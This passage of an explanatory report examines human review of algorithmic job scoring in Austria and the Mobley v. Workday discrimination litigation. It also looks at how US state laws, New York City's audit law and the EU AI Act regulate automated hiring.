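On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, finding that advisers truly decided. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, it relied on these safeguards:

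- Advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing their chances.
- AMS trained them to judge independently and to consider facts missing from the score, such as motivation.
- They could change the result, and had to do so if their own assessment differed.
- The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Advisers could see an explanation of each result and ask an AMAS representative in their regional office to check whether it was plausible.
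- They had to discuss the result with the jobseeker and record any disagreement.
- AMS monitored corrections, so that it could intervene if an adviser accepted every result.
- Each office had an ombudsperson for complaints.

NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of German slides on AI in public administration, lists several of the same safeguards and describes the score as a second opinion.

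Despite AMS's legal victory, AMAS cannot be revived because the data was deleted, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

### The ruling and the evidence

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation without using their own discretion. The court found no indication that AMS advisers would do this, given their instructions and the controls on them. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) summarises the ruling as confirming that advisers kept full decision-making authority.

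People who have the authority to overrule a recommendation may not use it. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were free to ignore every recommendation but followed most of them. However, they had no interview or additional facts to draw on, and they were choosing between equally good candidates. An AMS adviser would have known a good deal that the score left out, so the experiment does not show that the court was wrong.

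Poland is a closer comparison, because its clerks also met jobseekers in person and were allowed to change the result. They rarely did, and AMS's safeguards addressed some of the reasons. An adviser has less to fear from correcting a result when the employer requires corrections and checks for advisers who never make any. The safeguards did much less about the lack of time, because careful interviews and documentation take up the staff hours that AMAS was meant to save.

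The Swiss caseworkers had full discretion and used it to ignore the software. Advisers in Austria might have done the same. In that case, the court was right that the score would not be decisive, but AMS would have gained little from having it. Article 22 puts agencies in an awkward position, because they justify the cost of a scoring system by saying that the score matters, but then have to show that it doesn't matter very much to stay outside the article.

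Figures from the AMAS pilot, which began at the end of 2018, would have been better evidence than guidelines. They could have shown how often advisers changed a jobseeker's group, in which direction, and whether the changes proved right. PPC Land's account of the ruling mentions monitoring but gives no results.

The court's question was also narrower than the one that matters to jobseekers, which is whether advisers' corrections improve the scores. An adviser who changes scores on a whim is truly deciding, but does not improve them. If advisers were as pessimistic about jobseekers' chances as AMS claimed, their corrections could even have led to people losing support.

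### Conditions for effective review

Reviewers need enough time. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes for five résumés, or 48 seconds each. Even at that pace, one person would need about 32 hours to read the 2,404 applications that an average pymetrics position attracted. An employer with that many applications will learn more by reviewing a few carefully than by glancing at all of them.

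Reviewers also need information that the score doesn't contain. There is little reason to expect a reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it to judge better than the model. To learn more, an adviser can ask a jobseeker about debts or a recent course, and a recruiter can phone a candidate or set a short work task.

Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the score. None of the studies described here tested this, but Wilson and colleagues' participants chose fairly evenly when they had no recommendations to follow. This record also makes it possible to distinguish agreement from deference. Suppose an adviser handles 1,000 cases and initially disagrees with the software in 200 of them. She is deferring to the software if she then adopts its result in 190 of those cases, and ignoring it if she does so in only five. An override rate can't be used to distinguish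 deference from agreement, because an adviser who changes only ten results in 1,000 may have agreed with the other 990 from the start.

The organisation should track overrides by group and by whether they raised or lowered the score, and compare them with what happened later. A public employment service can make this comparison for every jobseeker. If advisers' overrides are right more often than the original scores, the service should encourage them, and may be able to add the facts the model lacked. If the overrides are usually wrong or mostly hurt one group, the advisers need better guidance.

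Finally, someone has to look at the candidates the tool rejects. Reading 100 rejected applications at 48 seconds each would take 80 minutes, though a proper review would take longer. If 5% of the rejected candidates were capable, a random sample of 100 would include at least one capable candidate more than 99% of the time. A larger sample could show whether the tool misses more capable people in one group than in another. An employer that also interviewed some of these candidates and hired the best would begin to collect the job outcomes that hiring data usually lack.

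## Who is legally answerable for a ranking

When a ranking shuts out a capable candidate, the employer can blame the vendor that built the tool, and the vendor can reply that the employer made the decision. Both would be partly right, because the vendor chooses the target, the training data and the criteria, while the employer writes the job description and decides whether to use the tool and what to do with the scores.

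Whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule can depend on how it uses a vendor's tool. Suppose the tool rates 100 Black and 100 white candidates "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It rates 20 Black and 30 white candidates "strong", and 30 Black and 20 white candidates "low". An employer that interviews everyone except the "low" group interviews 70 Black and 80 white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.88, which passes. An employer that interviews only the "strong" group interviews 20 Black and 30 white candidates, a ratio of 0.67, which fails.

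Candidates can't easily find out who was responsible for a ranking, since they seldom know that a score exists. Derek Mobley, who brought the leading US case on the question, received some of his rejection emails in the middle of the night and inferred that software had rejected him. In another California case, candidates allege that Eightfold AI built reports on them without their knowledge and used unverified outside information to rank their "likelihood of success" (HR Dive, 2026).

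### Mobley's claims against Workday

Workday sells personnel software, including the platform many employers use to receive job applications. Its customers include two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a news report from Dayton's BIN 1340 that draws on Reuters.

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He sued in February 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. His résumé showed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which suggests both his race and his age. Some employers also required a personality test, and he alleges that people with depression are likely to do worse on it.

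Mobley's hundred rejections are unusual but don't prove discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. Real chances are much lower for popular jobs, so some people would be rejected that often even if the software were unbiased. His case therefore depends on whether Workday's tools give worse results to whole groups.

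### The vendor as the employers' agent

Federal discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed.

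Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers gave it a traditional part of an employer's job, rejecting candidates or moving them on to an interview. A company that does this work can be liable as an agent, whether it uses people or software.

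At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

The theory doesn't cover every vendor. If an employer sorts candidates by age in a spreadsheet and rejects the older ones, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent. A keyword filter that applies the employer's own conditions is close to the spreadsheet, while a model that produces its own estimate of a candidate is much closer to a recruiter. A language model following an employer's written instructions falls between the two, and courts will probably have to consider how much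 of the judgement the employer left to the model.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue. At this stage she had to assume Mobley's allegations were true. Workday denies them, and told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control.

### A collective of candidates over 40

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward for a larger group in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Preliminary certification of a collective lets the plaintiffs notify people in a similar position, who can then choose to join. To get it, the plaintiffs need little more than plausible allegations, and the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence.

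The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received the result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

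Workday objected that it does not recommend candidates. Lin replied that a "low" result from Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a candidate's skills with the job posting, could count as a denied recommendation even if the software never rejects anyone by itself. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so notices might invite hundreds of millions of people to join the case. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

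A more serious objection was that employers use the features differently, so their effects could vary. Lin answered that the members share one central question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, and that it can be answered with statistics even if some employers show no gap. This is a reasonable basis for notifying people, but it may be harder to defend at trial. If Workday's tools, like those of pymetrics, produce large gaps at a minority of positions, one overall figure could understate the harm to some candidates. But testing each position separately would make it much harder to run a single case for everyone.

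Lin ruled in July 2025 that the collective also includes people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and in December approved a plan for the notices, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday argued next that the federal age law lets employees, but not candidates, challenge neutral practices that disadvantage older people. Two federal appeals courts had said the same in the cases against CareFusion and R.J. Reynolds. On 6 March 2026, Lin disagreed, partly because she found the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's longstanding reading of the law persuasive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July that she later refused to let Workday appeal immediately. Candidates can therefore pursue a claim in San Francisco that federal courts in Chicago or Atlanta would have to reject.

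Lin's ruling of 22 June could have wider effects. She held that people who live outside California can sue Workday under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because the company designs, maintains and operates its tools there. She also let a cancer survivor with asthma proceed with a disability claim, HR Dive reported. The plaintiffs argue that the tools use proxies for illness, such as medical leave and gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a race-based disparate impact claim, along with a claim that Workday's use of the same procedures in its own hiring made it liable as an employer.

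### Workday's filings against a group case

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. People normally have to join a collective, whereas a class seeking damages includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Workday disputes the plaintiffs' claim that it trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases.

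Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes. One opposes the classes, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

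In the other filing, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

The missing age analysis is the plaintiffs' most serious problem, because a disparate impact claim requires evidence of a gap between groups. Lin had suggested using graduation years to estimate age when identifying people to notify, and an expert might be able to estimate age the same way. The argument about missing scores is less fair, because candidates don't have the records. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, what score Candidate Skills Match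 had given.

Workday also points out that plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. This weakens any inference from rejections alone that the features caused harm, but it doesn't show that they are harmless, since most applications fail at any employer. A better test would be whether the gap in rejection rates between older and younger candidates is larger at the employers that used a disputed feature.

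Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, but few people would pay for lawyers and statisticians to challenge one low score. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the commission had relied on its own guidance about AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement as far as the law allows. In September 2025, the commission told its offices to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

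The order doesn't repeal the law. Congress wrote the disparate impact rule for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin into statute in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. A candidate must still file a charge with the commission before suing, but can go to court even if the commission declines to investigate. The commission can still pursue intentional discrimination, so the order would not have protected iTutorGroup, which allegedly programmed age limits into its software.

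However, candidates can no longer rely on the commission to investigate. It can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while a private plaintiff must usually sue first, based on whatever clues the rejection emails provide. State law therefore matters more than before, and Lin's June ruling could let candidates across the country use California's law when the vendor is based there. The Eightfold case relies instead on consumer-report laws, which give people the right to see and dispute reports about themselves without having to prove that outcomes differ between groups.

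### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer that has justified a practice can still lose a disparate impact case about race or sex if the candidate identifies a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose and the employer refuses to adopt it.

Software makes such alternatives easier to find, because a developer can train many models on the same records and compare them. Kern and colleagues, for example, built models of German unemployment that were equally accurate but had different gaps between Germans and non-Germans. An employer choosing between two similarly accurate hiring models would find it hard to justify the one with the larger gap.

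The alternative usually has some drawback. Li and colleagues' exploring model selected far more Black and Hispanic candidates than their standard model, but was slightly less accurate. A court would have to decide whether such a model serves the firm's purpose well enough, and the statute doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer must give up. The firm could hardly call the exploring model unworkable, because it was still much more accurate than the firm's own recruiters.

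The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores also rules out alternatives that use different cutoffs by race or sex. For age, federal law doesn't require employers to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The Supreme Court said in Smith v. City of Jackson that an employer relying on a reasonable factor other than age doesn't have to show that it had no less discriminatory option. Workday could therefore defend the federal age claim without showing that it couldn't have built a less discriminatory model.

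In race and sex cases, the candidate has to prove that an alternative exists, but the vendor holds the model and the training data. An employer that licenses a finished tool may be able to change the cutoff or buy another tool, but it can't retrain the model. If courts adopt Lin's agent theory, candidates can sue the vendor, which is able to search for an alternative.

### Laws written for automated hiring

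Lawsuits come after the harm. Several newer laws try to prevent it or make it visible.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirements | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Enforcement began July 2023 |
| California's civil rights rules on automated decisions | Employers and their agents | No discriminatory use of automated systems; records kept for four years | October 2025 |
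| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | Employers | No AI with a discriminatory effect; no zip codes as proxies; notice | January 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Employers | Use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim | October 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Developers and organisations using their tools | Notice, an explanation after a rejection, correction of data, human review | January 2027 |
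| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Vendors and employers | Bias controls, documentation, records, human oversight, notice | December 2027 |

New York's law is the best-known attempt to make employers publish audit results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a lawsuit. Audits may also pool data from several employers, which can hide gaps at individual employers.

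The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the score is the only factor, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule a conclusion reached another way. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and they don't have to report the decision. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had no tool it covers.

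Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely looked for violations. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Candidates who don't know they were scored are unlikely to complain, so a system that relies on complaints will find few violations.

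California does not require employers to audit for bias, but it gives them a reason to test for it, because its rules let courts consider whether they did, how good and recent the tests were, and how they responded to the results. The rules also define an agent as someone who performs an employer's traditional functions, including screening candidates. This definition is close to Lin's reading of federal law. Separate state privacy rules, with a compliance date of January 2027, will give candidates notice and some rights to opt out when software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

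Illinois and Connecticut put the duty on employers. Mills calls Connecticut's ban on using AI as a defence the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. The ban may change less than that suggests, because employers already couldn't avoid federal discrimination law by delegating hiring to somebody else.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required organisations using high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. It was due to take effect at the end of June 2026, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law about notices, explanations and review. The new law will make it easier for rejected candidates to correct errors such as a wrong employment date, but it drops the requirement that employers assess their tools for bias in advance.

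The EU AI Act gives vendors and employers different duties, according to what each is able to do. Vendors of recruitment tools must manage risks, examine training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with authority to intervene, keep the system's records for at least six months and tell candidates that the tool is being used. An employer that substantially modifies a tool takes on the vendor's duties. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

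A vendor still has these duties if it calls its score advisory. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a human decision, but never those that profile people, which includes scoring candidates. This avoids the main weakness of New York's definition and goes beyond Article 22 of the GDPR, which may or may not apply depending on how much weight the score carries. But the Act doesn't require vendors to publish impact ratios, so candidates and researchers may learn less from it than they would from the New York law if it were properly enforced.

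The duties also do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for employment tools to 2 December 2027. Until then, candidates in the EU must rely mainly on equal treatment law and the GDPR.

### Whether compliance costs drive employers back to unrecorded judgement

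Employers can avoid the bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires by having recruiters screen résumés without the software. Recruiters who skim résumés leave few records of why they rejected a candidate. If recruiters are also less accurate or more biased than the software, a law meant to protect candidates could leave those candidates worse off.

This is a reasonable worry for small employers. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer with 50,000 applications pays 40 cents for each, but one with 500 pays $40 and might sensibly go back to reading them. Large employers, which may get thousands of applications for a single position, have less reason to give up scoring. They can save more by keeping the tool and calling its scores advisory. The small number of audits published in New York fits that explanation, though it would also fit employers having stopped using scores.

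An employer that goes back from scoring to recruiters' judgement still faces legal risk. The Supreme Court held in Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988) that candidates and employees can bring disparate impact claims over subjective judgements as well as tests. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule also cover interviews and reviews of application forms. But a gap in selection rates between groups is harder to trace to its cause when managers have written nothing down, so an employer may still feel safer without a score.

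Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by requiring large employers to record selection rates by group at each stage of hiring, whether software or a recruiter makes the choice. An employer would then save little paperwork by dropping a tool. Vendors could do the technical testing and spread the cost over their customers. Workday says it has more than 11,500. Each employer would still have to check the results for its own positions, because the vendor doesn't control which candidates apply or where the employer sets the cutoff.
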